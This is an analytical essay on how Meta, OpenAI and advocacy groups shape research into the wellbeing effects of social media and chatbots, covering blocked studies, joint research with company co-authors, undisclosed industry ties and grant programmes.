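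In messages unsealed in the California litigation in October 2026, a Meta researcher complained that "Legal is trying to block or redesign" a long-term study of young people's emotions that Meta was running with the University of Chicago (O'Connor, 2026, *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*). The researchers asked whether the lawyers would approve the study if it covered only social support and positive outcomes. They also asked whether they were right that the lawyers would reject a longitudinal study (one that follows the same people over time) "of any kind".

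If O'Connor's account is right, the lawyers' influence was more serious than a veto over a manuscript, because a study that asks only about benefits can't find harm. There would be nothing to suppress later, and the published paper wouldn't reveal the lawyers' role. O'Connor, a firm critic of Meta who co-wrote *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, infers that the lawyers feared what the study might find. The quoted messages are consistent with that, but lawyers can have other worries about a long study of minors, including consent and data protection.

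Other notes concern a plan to work with the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the plan aimed, among other things, to get credit for proposing an assessment of social media and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions". The fallback was to work with another group and "ensure product feature evaluations are excluded".

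Meeting notes show what people hoped to do, which may differ from what they did. One Meta executive hoped that the statistician Andrew Gelman would write a "take-down piece" about Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who argues that social media harms teenagers. Gelman says that nobody at Meta ever contacted him about Haidt (Heer, 2026, *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*).

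### What AI developers have held back

AI developers have fewer documented cases, and none so far resembles Project Mercury. In the best-known case, in 2020, Google told Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired her for refusing. Google said that it had accepted her resignation and that the paper overlooked relevant research. The paper still came out the following year, but other employees could see that the dispute had ended Gebru's time at the company.

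WIRED reported in December 2025, partly from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had grown more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to jobs and the wider economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was under pressure to act as an advocate for the company. OpenAI said that it had widened the scope of its economic research. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects. The report doesn't establish that OpenAI blocked a particular finding, but it is still relevant to research on wellbeing, because a company that becomes cautious about one kind of bad news may become cautious about others.

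OpenAI published its finding that the heaviest users of ChatGPT tended to do worse. The study gave its safety researchers the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. Their doubts were reasonable, since the link with heavy use was only a correlation. But a reminder to take a break takes little effort to add and is easy to reverse, so it didn't need strong evidence.

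### Would forced disclosure stop companies from looking?

Companies might stop studying harm if they had to publish everything they learned about it. A senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury in 2026 that the company should keep its user research private. The analyst had seen such work "misinterpreted and misrepresented" during a famous leak, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. People misrepresent the research in this way when they repeat the "one in three" figure without saying which girls it covers.

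Suppose an internal study would bring a developer $2 million in product improvements but has a 30% chance of finding a harm, and news of that harm would cost $10 million in lawsuits and lost users. If the developer must disclose the result, the study's expected cost is $3 million, so the developer will run it only if it can keep the result secret. Forced disclosure could hurt users in this case, because a company that privately finds a harm sometimes fixes it.

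Companies already avoid sensitive research, even without a general duty to disclose it. Meta's lawyers allegedly steered virtual reality researchers away from sensitive data because of what regulators might do with it. The U.S. Chamber's brief cites a guide for corporate lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. A lawsuit can expose any internal study years later, before the company has a chance to explain it. Requiring every developer to publish all its studies, with their methods and limitations, would at least put favourable results next to unfavourable ones.

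Like trial registration, a disclosure requirement would do nothing about questions a company has never studied. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that while some users were becoming delusional in long conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. The risk that disclosure will discourage research is greatest where the law doesn't require companies to do the research, as with chatbots but not new drugs. A developer that had to measure its users' dependence every year would gain much less from avoiding the subject.

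## Does a study change when company staff are co-authors?

Company employees who co-author a study take part from the start, whereas pre-publication review gives a company a say only once a manuscript exists. They know which records the company keeps and what each variable means, and they can run experiments on the live product. OpenAI's staff contributed in all these ways to the joint study with MIT, although neither side has stated who had the final say. Knowing the data also lets employees influence which questions seem answerable, which designs seem practical and how the team explains an odd result. Readers can't see this influence, because most of it happens in meetings.

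### The emotional contagion experiment

In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users for a week. It hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another, then counted the emotional words in both groups' own posts. A Facebook data scientist and two academics published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, a fifth of what Zhao and colleagues found for loneliness after people gave up AI. With so many users, even an effect too small to notice can be statistically significant.

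The dispute that followed was mostly about ethics. *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research*, a journal editorial, describes a public outcry and discusses when such studies need informed consent and approval from an ethics committee. Facebook had not asked these users whether they wanted to take part, and the paper treated their acceptance of the site's data policy as consent. Cornell University, where one of the academics worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the experiment, because Facebook had run it and the professor had seen only the results. Keeping the raw data inside the company therefore also meant that the university's ethics board did not review the experiment.

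Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that journals have waived ethics approval for other company experiments, which lets companies publish studies that academics could not ethically repeat. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, avoided the problem by observing Twitter users for a week without altering what they saw.

### The 2020 election project

Meta's next major collaboration, which studied how Facebook and Instagram affected users during the 2020 US presidential election, had far better safeguards. Its academic leaders were Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that they picked 15 more researchers. Stroud and Tucker already had ties to Meta and could choose only people who had worked with the company through Social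 Science One, but some of those they chose were longtime critics of Meta.

The academics who worked with Meta had more control than most of the drug researchers whose contracts became public. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) explain that the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis plan and the text, and that Meta could not block any result. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money for taking part. They preregistered their plans before the data were available. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys, and its ethics board approved the project.

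Meta's staff handled individual users' records. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* reports that the academics had turned down temporary jobs at Meta to stay independent. Without those jobs, they could not see the raw data. They could check the code, watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen and work with data that did not identify anyone. But they could have missed an extraction error like the one that removed half of US users from Facebook's link data.

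The academics and Meta's staff ran four main experiments.

| Change | Effect on what people saw or did | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, in place of Facebook's algorithm | Share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by over two-thirds; uncivil content fell by almost half | No significant change in polarization |
| No reshared posts | Less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources | No significant change in polarization |
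| About a third less content from politically like-minded sources | Less uncivil content and misinformation | No measurable effect on eight preregistered measures |
| Six weeks off Facebook or Instagram | Less political participation, mainly online | No significant change in polarization |

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reported the experiment on like-minded sources in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. An observational paper from the same project tracked the political news available to 208 million US users. It found that liberals and conservatives saw largely different news, and that Facebook's algorithm and users' own sharing both widened the gap.

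Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the first results as good news for the company. He wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023) that there was "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause" harmful polarization. The word "alone" makes this easy to defend, since hardly anyone thinks social media is the only cause. The studies also changed people's feeds for only three months, during an election they were hearing about everywhere else, so the results can't show what years of using Facebook do.

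### "Independence by permission"

The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He watched 350 online meetings, interviewed 41 people and had access to emails and drafts. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), he stood by his published description of the studies as "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking". But he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think future collaborations should copy it.

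Part of his concern was that Meta decided what the academics could try. Some of them wanted to invent new features that might reduce polarization, and Meta refused. So they could test what happened when Facebook removed reshared posts, but not whether a newly designed feed would be better for people. A chatbot developer could set the same limit by letting academics compare its existing voices but not build one that encourages lonely users to call a friend.

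The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what was possible. Former employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said that they could have used network data after all, and that another team had a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta's staff had been evasive or had misunderstood the request. He found them more forthcoming about methods, on which they offered many suggestions and the academics made the final choice.

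The order of the papers may also have helped Meta. Its researchers expected the feed experiments to show small effects and recommended finishing them first, so the first headlines suggested that Facebook did little harm. Wagner points out that experiments are also quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals, so the academics had their own reasons to agree. His account contains no example of Meta changing a finding, but it shows that researchers can have full control over their conclusions and much less control over what they get to study.

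He also had practical objections. Meta paid for everything, and few academics elsewhere in the world could afford to spend years on a project without pay.

### The 63 temporary measures

While the feed experiments were running, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's feed, known as "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud and other inflammatory content. Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that, in one of these experiments, Facebook's algorithm showed people 40.9% less untrustworthy content than a newest-first feed, but they didn't mention the measures. Readers could easily conclude that the algorithm normally protects people from misinformation, when some of that protection was temporary.

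Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Using link data Facebook had released through Social Science One, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views dropped by about 24% from election day.

For every 100 pieces of untrustworthy content in the newest-first feed, the algorithm showed about 59, or 41% fewer. If the measures had cut the algorithm's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have shown about 78 without them, or 22% fewer. However, the drop started about 40 days into the 90-day experiment, and allowing for that makes the difference 32%. On either estimate, the algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed without the measures, but its advantage would have been smaller. These estimates are rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy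 content differently and the measures may have affected both feeds. Misinformation may also have surged after the election, in which case the measures had a larger effect than the 24% drop suggests.

Outsiders can't improve much on this estimate because the public has never seen the full list of 63 measures, which Meta gave to Congress. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that a leaked congressional memo describes 12 of them. It also reports that Meta switched some of the measures off within weeks of the election and restored them after the attack on the US Capitol in January.

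Guess and colleagues stood by their results and said they had warned that the picture was more complicated than Meta suggested. Their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results. That general caution was fair, but readers couldn't tell from it that the ranking system had changed during the experiment. *Science* published an editorial saying that the changes may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

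Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the measures to fitting air filters on a factory only while someone measures its pollution. The comparison fits the effect on the study but is unfair if it implies a motive. Meta was responding to an election crisis, The Wall Street Journal had reported on its emergency plans in October 2020, and there is no evidence that the company wanted to influence the research. Preregistration commits researchers to a plan, but it could not have stopped Meta from changing its product. Having Meta employees on the team should have helped, since they were well placed to find out about the changes and explain them to readers.

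González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two of the project's academics, reject the charge that they let Meta control how they coded their variables (*Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*). Their critics answer in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that the project relied on Meta's own classifiers, which outsiders can't reproduce. Both sides may be right. In the experiment on like-minded sources, a Meta classifier predicted whether each user was liberal or conservative. The academics chose how to use those predictions, but they had not built the classifier.

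### How a statistical correction changed a result

The most disputed finding from the deactivation experiment concerns votes. Allcott and colleagues scored a vote for Donald Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, the same change as if 1.3% of Trump's voters had switched to Biden.

The *p-value* for this result was 0.015. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from zero if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. But the more outcomes they test, the more likely they are to get a low p-value by luck. This experiment had eight main outcomes on each of two platforms. With 16 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 56%.

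The team therefore used a correction for the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the results that researchers declare significant. A simple version ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. The vote result ranked third, behind two results on political participation, which gives

0.015 × 16 / 3 = 0.08.

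The more refined version the team used gave a corrected value, or *q-value*, of 0.076. This was above their preregistered limit of 0.05, so the result was not significant.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta has applied a looser standard to favorable findings. In a study of Facebook's benefits for wellbeing, Meta's researchers counted p-values below 0.1 as significant, and even the corrected value of 0.076 would have fallen below that threshold. A company that applies a looser standard to benefits than to harms will find more benefits, even if each standard is defensible by itself.

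In this experiment, though, the case for the correction is good. The academics had the final say over it, they committed to it before they had the results, and it applied equally to findings that would please or embarrass Meta. Other evidence suggests that the vote result was partly due to chance. People's opinions of Trump barely changed, and Allcott and colleagues would have expected a change that small to produce an effect on votes of about 0.008, not 0.026.

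The correction didn't hide the finding either. Allcott and colleagues put it in their abstract and wrote that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. It also made the headline of Nieman Lab's *People who got off Facebook for 6 pivotal weeks in 2020* (2024). The danger is that someone later summarises the paper as finding "no significant effect" without adding that the 95% confidence interval, from 0.005 to 0.046, excludes zero.

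### Happiness after leaving Facebook or Instagram

The same experiment produced the project's most direct evidence on wellbeing, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked participants how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks, and combined the answers into one score. Meta had deactivated some participants' accounts for six weeks and the others' for only the first week, so the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

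| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| People who completed the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 standard deviations | 0.041 standard deviations |
| Raw p-value | Below 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Corrected value | 0.002 | 0.139 |

The improvements are small. Leaving Facebook would move someone from the 50th percentile of the group to about the 52nd. That improvement is 22% of the average effect of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness. For Instagram, it is 15%.

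The raw p-value for Instagram is almost the same as the one for votes, but the corrected value is nearly twice as large. The team listed emotional state as a secondary outcome, so they corrected for all 61 primary and secondary outcomes, most of them political. A reader interested only in wellbeing has little reason to demand stronger evidence just because the same survey also asked about voting, and Allcott and colleagues report the raw p-value partly for such readers. The Instagram result would have counted as significant in a study with emotional state as its only primary outcome.

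The improvement from leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations. This fits a common worry about the app, but the team had not preregistered the comparison, and the differences between age and sex groups could be due to chance (p = 0.062).

Several Meta employees co-wrote the paper, which found that people felt better without the company's products, a result Meta can't have welcomed. Meta never published Project Mercury, an internal study that allegedly had a similar finding. The two studies may have differed in quality, but Meta had also given up the power to block publication of the joint study. The paper still did not appear until April 2025, more than four years after the election. The team had originally planned to publish the political and emotional results together but decided they would not fit in one paper. There is no sign that Meta caused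 the delay.

### What a short break can miss

If a harm builds up over years, five weeks may be too short to undo it. Someone who lost touch with friends during ten years on Facebook won't get them back in five weeks. The same would be true of someone who relies on a chatbot for comfort and has stopped confiding in anyone else.

Also, when one person takes a break, everyone else stays online. If Instagram makes a whole school more anxious about appearance, a student who deletes the app still spends the day with classmates who use it. A study of Facebook's original spread through US colleges in 2004 and 2005 captures more of these group effects, because whole campuses gained access together. It found that Facebook worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, although the site was very different then.

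The results also depend on what people do instead of using the product. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so their total phone time did not fall. The experiment therefore compared Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, and any harm common to all of them would not have shown up in the results. People who gave up ChatGPT could likewise switch to Claude. Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem by blocking other AI services too.

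The people who most need studying may also refuse to take part. Meta showed the Facebook invitation to 10.6 million users, and fewer than 0.2% of them were in the main analysis. The researchers weighted the results to match Facebook's users on characteristics such as education and political party, but they couldn't weight for how hard people would find it to stop using Facebook. Someone who can't bear to give it up for six weeks is unlikely to do so for $150. The experiment also excluded anyone under 18.

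Participants' expectations could instead make a harm look larger than it is, as in Project Mercury. The researchers reduced this risk by having the comparison group leave for a week too.

### Can anyone isolate the effect of co-authorship?

Nobody has randomly assigned studies to have company co-authors. The closest comparison is between the project's 2020 experiment and a similar one that two of its lead researchers, the Stanford economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, ran without Meta's staff before the 2018 midterm elections. In 2018, leaving Facebook reduced polarization over political issues by 0.10 standard deviations. In 2020, they found no significant effect, and their confidence interval ruled out anything larger than 0.04. Emotional state also improved less in 2020.

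There are good explanations for this besides Meta's involvement. Political news was widespread in 2020, so leaving Facebook made less difference to what people heard, and the two surveys asked about different issues. The 2020 experiment was also more than ten times larger. Small studies tend to attract attention when they happen to find large effects, so a bigger study will often find a smaller effect, whoever writes it. Meta also provided money, data and employees together, so it is impossible to tell what difference the employees alone made.

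A team with company co-authors can still publish an unfavourable result, at least when the academics have the final say and the company has no veto. But control over the manuscript did not let the academics study interventions that Meta had already ruled out. Removing Meta's employees from the author list would not have solved this, because the company would still have controlled the data and the product. Readers would also have known less about who was involved.

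## How do grants and industry ties shape the wider field?

A paper with no company employees among its authors may still have links to a company. An author, or the editor who accepted the paper, might have had a grant from Meta two years earlier. Such a link gives the company no say over the manuscript. But if such links are common, companies could influence which researchers do well and which questions they study.

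In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) tried to count grants and industry ties. They studied social media, but the four companies they looked at (Meta, X, Google and Microsoft) also have chatbots.

### Counting the ties

The team collected 295 articles on social media by 1,210 authors, published in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They looked for *disclosable ties*, meaning past funding, collaboration or employment recent enough that a journal's rules would require authors to declare it. The rules cover the previous three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

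They looked for ties in OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, and in the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships. They checked every funding and employment tie by hand against a second source.

| What they looked for | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% |
| A tie that readers could find anywhere in the paper | 20% |
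| A disclosable tie in public records | 49% |
| An academic editor with a disclosable tie | 35% of the 167 papers that had academic editors |

Authors declared no competing interests in 227 of the papers, but the team found disclosable ties for about 95 of these (42%). None of the editors' ties appeared in the published articles. Journals rarely name peer reviewers, but 49 of the papers named a total of 82, and 30% of those reviewers had a tie recent enough to count.

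Papers with ties also had about twice the impact of the others, on measures such as citations and news coverage. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't know why. Company publicity could explain it, but so could better data, since a study possible only with Meta's records may deserve more attention.

### How much does a tie mean?

The 49% depends on a broad definition. A paper counts if even one author has a tie to any of the four companies, even if the paper never mentions that company's product. Only 21% of individual authors had a tie. The two figures are consistent, because a paper by three authors picked at random would have about a 50% chance of including at least one with a tie.

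The most common tie was collaboration with company employees, and it is debatable whether journals require authors to declare it. *Competing Interests*, the policy of *Nature*'s publisher, Springer Nature, lists funding, employment and shares, but not past papers written with a company's staff. The list is explicitly open-ended and mentions "professional interests", so a strict reader could include such papers. But an academic who once co-wrote a paper on medical images with a Google employee, and now studies Twitter, could honestly believe there was nothing to declare.

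This can't explain the whole gap between 49% and 20%. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a similar mix of funding, collaboration and employment ties whether or not the paper disclosed a tie, which suggests that authors also left out grants.

The count may also be too low. The team compared the public records with the CVs that many academic editors post online. The records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The method also misses most consulting, shares and unrestricted gifts. Some of these missing ties would not raise the count, because they belong to people the team had already included.

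### Where the 80% comes from

Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. They found a tie through an author or editor for 194 of the 295 papers. For the other 101, they assumed each paper had two reviewers and used the named reviewers to estimate how often at least one would have a tie.

If 30% of reviewers have ties, the chance that at least one of two reviewers has them is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Applying this to the 101 papers gives a total of about 83%, slightly above the published 79.9%. The difference presumably comes from the team's statistical model. It is more important to know how the total would change if the 30% rate were wrong.

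| Share of reviewers with ties | Chance that at least one of two has a tie | Papers with any tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 66% |
| 10% | 19% | 72% |
| 30% | 51% | 83% |
| 40% | 64% | 88% |

The 30% comes from reviewers who agreed to be named, and they may differ from those who didn't. The calculation also assumes that one reviewer's ties are independent of the other's. If editors tend to choose reviewers from the same circle, ties will cluster in fewer papers and the total will be lower. Two-thirds is therefore the more reliable number, and the rest is extrapolated from 82 people.

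The paper describes the remaining fifth as the papers likely to be independent of industry *influence*, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The paper counts a reviewer who had a small Microsoft grant four years ago the same as an author whose salary Meta pays.

The team also have industry ties, if ties are defined loosely enough. They disclose that Google and Meta paid for accommodation at conferences two of them attended, and that a research centre to which both belong has received money from Microsoft. They haven't released their data or core code, because these would identify the researchers they counted. That is considerate, but it means outsiders can't check whether a particular tie was real.

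### What should journals do about it?

According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry*, Bak-Coleman wants journals to audit the social media research they have published and correct papers that broke their rules. This seems reasonable, and an audit would also settle some doubts about the count of undisclosed ties, since authors could explain ties that look worse than they are.

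Deciding who should edit the papers is harder. Of the papers handled by editors with industry ties, 11% (about six) were by the editor's current or recent co-authors. The team found no such case among the other editors. Under Springer Nature's policy, editors should step aside if, for example, they have published with an author, so a journal could act on these cases without taking a position on industry ties.

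Excluding every editor with a company tie would have greater drawbacks. *Current policies governing editorial conflicts of interest are ineffective* (2023) estimates that 30% of the papers it examined would have gone to less suitable editors if journals had enforced their conflict-of-interest rules. It proposes making editors' conflicts public instead. Exclusion could rule out many suitable editors in social media research, because authors with six or more papers in these leading journals almost always had a tie.

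### Ties and topics

Company support could also change what researchers study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the papers into five topics by the sources they cited. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, such as how networks are structured. This fits a worry that companies prefer research on users' choices to research on the product. People who run experiments on sharing headlines may also have more to discuss with Meta's staff.

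The share of mental health papers with industry ties was close to the average for all topics, which was about half. This is mildly reassuring, because these papers are the closest to research on chatbots and wellbeing. But each topic contained only 31 to 82 papers. With 50 papers, a share of 49% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate excess. It also didn't compare findings within a topic. If researchers with ties studied how teenagers' beliefs affect their mood, while the others studied what Instagram showed teenagers, both would count as mental health research.

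### Industrial selection

A company can change what a field appears to know without changing anyone's mind. In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) use the history of medicine and a mathematical model to argue that industry funding can bias a scientific community without corrupting any of its members. This process, which they call *industrial selection*, requires researchers who use different methods and a system that rewards merit. The company supports researchers whose honest methods already tend to give results it likes. That support lets them do more research, which brings them the usual rewards for productive scientists.

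Grants can change a field's overall results even if no laboratory changes its methods. Suppose half the laboratories studying whether a chatbot makes people dependent follow heavy users for a year, a method that finds harm in 80% of studies. The other half run four-week trials on ordinary users, which find harm in 20%. If each group publishes 100 studies, 100 of the 200 find harm, or 50%. If a developer's grants then allow the second group to double its output to 200 studies, 40 of those will find harm. The field's total falls to 120 out of 300, or 40%.

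The effect can grow if the better-funded laboratories also train more students, who go on to use the methods they learned. The second group's output might then reach four times the first's, and later eight times. The share of studies finding harm would fall to 32% and then to about 27%.

Registration wouldn't reveal any of this, because every study is honest and published. Disclosing funding would help, but readers would learn more by sorting the studies by method. They would see that year-long studies mostly find harm and short ones mostly don't, and could then argue about which is right. The short trials might be right. If chatbots are harmless, a method that finds harm 80% of the time is a bad one, and the company's money would have moved the field closer to the truth, though only by luck, because the company chose the laboratories for their results.

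Holman and Bruner also argue that independent funding can make the bias worse unless it comes with further restrictions. This could happen if a public funder favours researchers with long publication lists, because it would then give more money to the laboratories that the company has already made productive.

Models like this show that a bias is possible but don't measure its size. *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning* (Schöppl, 2025) used a less simplified simulation, in which industry either steered scientists towards uninformative experiments or passed on only misleading results from its private research. It still found that industry influence was a plausible threat, even under highly optimistic assumptions about the scientists.

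The social media figures are consistent with industrial selection but can't confirm it. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration, partly because only 21% of authors had any ties. If those 21% had all had equal support, the top tenth would still have held nearly half. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also can't tell whether companies chose researchers who were already prominent or helped make them prominent.

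### OpenAI's grants

AI developers have begun to fund research on their products' psychological effects. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million for independent projects. The company received more than 1,000 applications in under three weeks. If every grant were the maximum of $100,000, the program would fund only 20 projects.

OpenAI (2025) gave applicants nine useful examples of topics, including how people in different cultures express distress, how well safeguards handle slang, and how a chatbot should talk to teenagers or to someone who is grieving. Most of them would help the company improve what ChatGPT says, but none directly addresses whether using ChatGPT for months makes people lonelier or more dependent. Applicants could propose other topics, so a project on dependence may well have won a grant, but people seeking funding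 tend to pay close attention to such lists.

In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) call OpenAI's grant programme *grantwashing*, their term for a company spending very little on research that cannot succeed because the company withholds the information and resources the research needs. They point out that the median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918, more than six times OpenAI's maximum grant. They also object that OpenAI offered no records of how people use its products. They write that Meta gave six scientists $50,000 each in 2019 to study safety and wellbeing on Instagram.

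At the $100 per person that participants received in OpenAI and MIT's trial, $100,000 would pay for 1,000 people and nothing else. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.18 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.10 would take about 3,100 people, who would cost $310,000. Small trials would therefore tend to be inconclusive.

However, Matias and Epps go too far when they write that these studies "inevitably" produce inconclusive results. Collecting the slang teenagers use for self-harm doesn't require thousands of participants, and it might help a safety classifier miss fewer people. Small grants can also pay for the pilot study a public funder wants to see first. OpenAI planned to decide within about six weeks of opening the programme, which is very fast for a research funder and matters when the product changes every few months. The number of applications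 suggests many researchers had ideas they couldn't otherwise pay for.

Their other worry is about trust, and it is harder to answer. In their own research, they found that grieving families who blame a technology company refuse to talk to scientists who take its money. A researcher who accepts a $5,000 grant could lose the participants whose experiences matter most, and a lawyer could easily use the grant to discredit the researcher in court.

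OpenAI said in January 2026 that it had notified the successful applicants, but it didn't name them and does not appear to have published a list of projects or any results since. Some projects will have had less than a year, so the absence of results means little. The missing list matters more. OpenAI could publish the project titles with almost no effort, and without them nobody will be able to count how many of the funded studies were never published.

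A second programme, described in OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), meets some of these criticisms.

| | Mental health grants, December 2025 | Teen development grants, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Up to $2 million | $5 million |
| Each project | $5,000 to $100,000 | Up to $1 million |
| Who selects | "Internal researchers and experts" | "Internal experts and advisors" |
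| Applicants' conflicts of interest | Not mentioned in the call | Applicants must disclose them |
| Publication | Papers are one suggested output | Strongly encouraged but not required |
| OpenAI's usage data | Not offered | Not offered |

A million dollars is enough to fund a serious trial. The suggested topics this time include how different patterns of use relate to teenagers' development. OpenAI also says it will judge whether a project can produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable" to AI companies.

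The grant's selection criteria include how well a project complements OpenAI's internal research agenda, so the company's priorities will affect which outside questions get money. Researchers must send OpenAI an update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report when they finish, but they don't have to report to anyone else. If a team finds that ChatGPT harms teenagers and never publishes it, the finding will reach OpenAI but not the public. This could happen without any pressure from the company, since academics abandon papers for many reasons. OpenAI could prevent it by making a public report a condition of the grant.

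OpenAI is creating a much broader tie through free access to its models. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* reports that each researcher will get a year of access roughly equivalent to the $200-a-month service and can invite four colleagues. At the list price, 100,000 accounts would cost $240 million. The programme is for research in mathematics and the sciences, not for studying AI itself, and it is hard to object to giving researchers in those fields better tools.

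Springer Nature's policy counts equipment and supplies as research support when they come from an organisation that could gain or lose from a paper. On that reading, a computer scientist with a free ChatGPT account would have to declare it in a paper on ChatGPT's effects. If most of a department has accounts, readers will learn very little from such declarations and will find it harder to pick out the larger ties.

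### When campaigners support the research

Other funders also prefer certain results. The AI Psychological Research Coalition is a US non-profit that brings psychologists together with campaigning groups. It launched in February 2026 as the AI Psychological *Harms* Research Coalition. Its partners include the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for safer technology, and Fairplay, which campaigns for laws to protect children from AI. Fairplay (2026) welcomed the coalition as a source of "pioneering research into the threat that AI poses".

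The coalition held its first conference on 19 and 20 October 2026 at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Chatterjee (2026), in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, described a gathering of psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups. The fullest account, the SmarterArticles blog's *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), reports that the event was by invitation only and that the organisers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities. The Social Media Victims Law Center, the National Institutes of Health and the American Psychological Association sent representatives. An official from the Future of Life Institute, one of the event's partners, said, "We are in a public health emergency".

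Participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research:

- mental illness
- cognitive functioning
- social functioning
- emotion and identity
- overreliance and dependency
- how people come to know things
- child and adolescent development

These are sensible priorities, and they include the questions about dependence that OpenAI's first list left out. The coalition also plans to coordinate funding opportunities and public relations support for research teams and policy groups. Its literature review describes the coalition as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy".

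Industrial selection can also increase the share of studies that find harm. In the example above, if a campaigning group doubled the output of the laboratories that usually find harm, that share would rise from 50% to 60%. A young psychologist whose trial finds no effect might reasonably wonder whether she will be invited back or get help publicising the paper. Law firms that sue technology companies gain financially from evidence of harm, and campaigners who have already announced an emergency would find it awkward to retract the claim. There is no evidence so far that the coalition has influenced a finding.

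Campaigners can also choose how to present a number, as OpenAI did when it led with the rarity of emotional use. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who helped set up the coalition, surveyed more than 2,000 middle school students in one US state. According to SmarterArticles, two to four children in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. In a class of 25, that is 8% to 16%, so the same answers could be reported as "most children prefer people".

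The coalition is collecting stories from adults who have noticed significant changes in behaviour, mood or relationships, in themselves or someone they know, after prolonged AI use. Researchers can learn from these stories about a problem nobody thought to measure, but they can't tell how common it is, because people whose lives haven't changed have nothing to submit. The stories are also anonymous, so researchers may find it hard to check them against chat logs or medical records.

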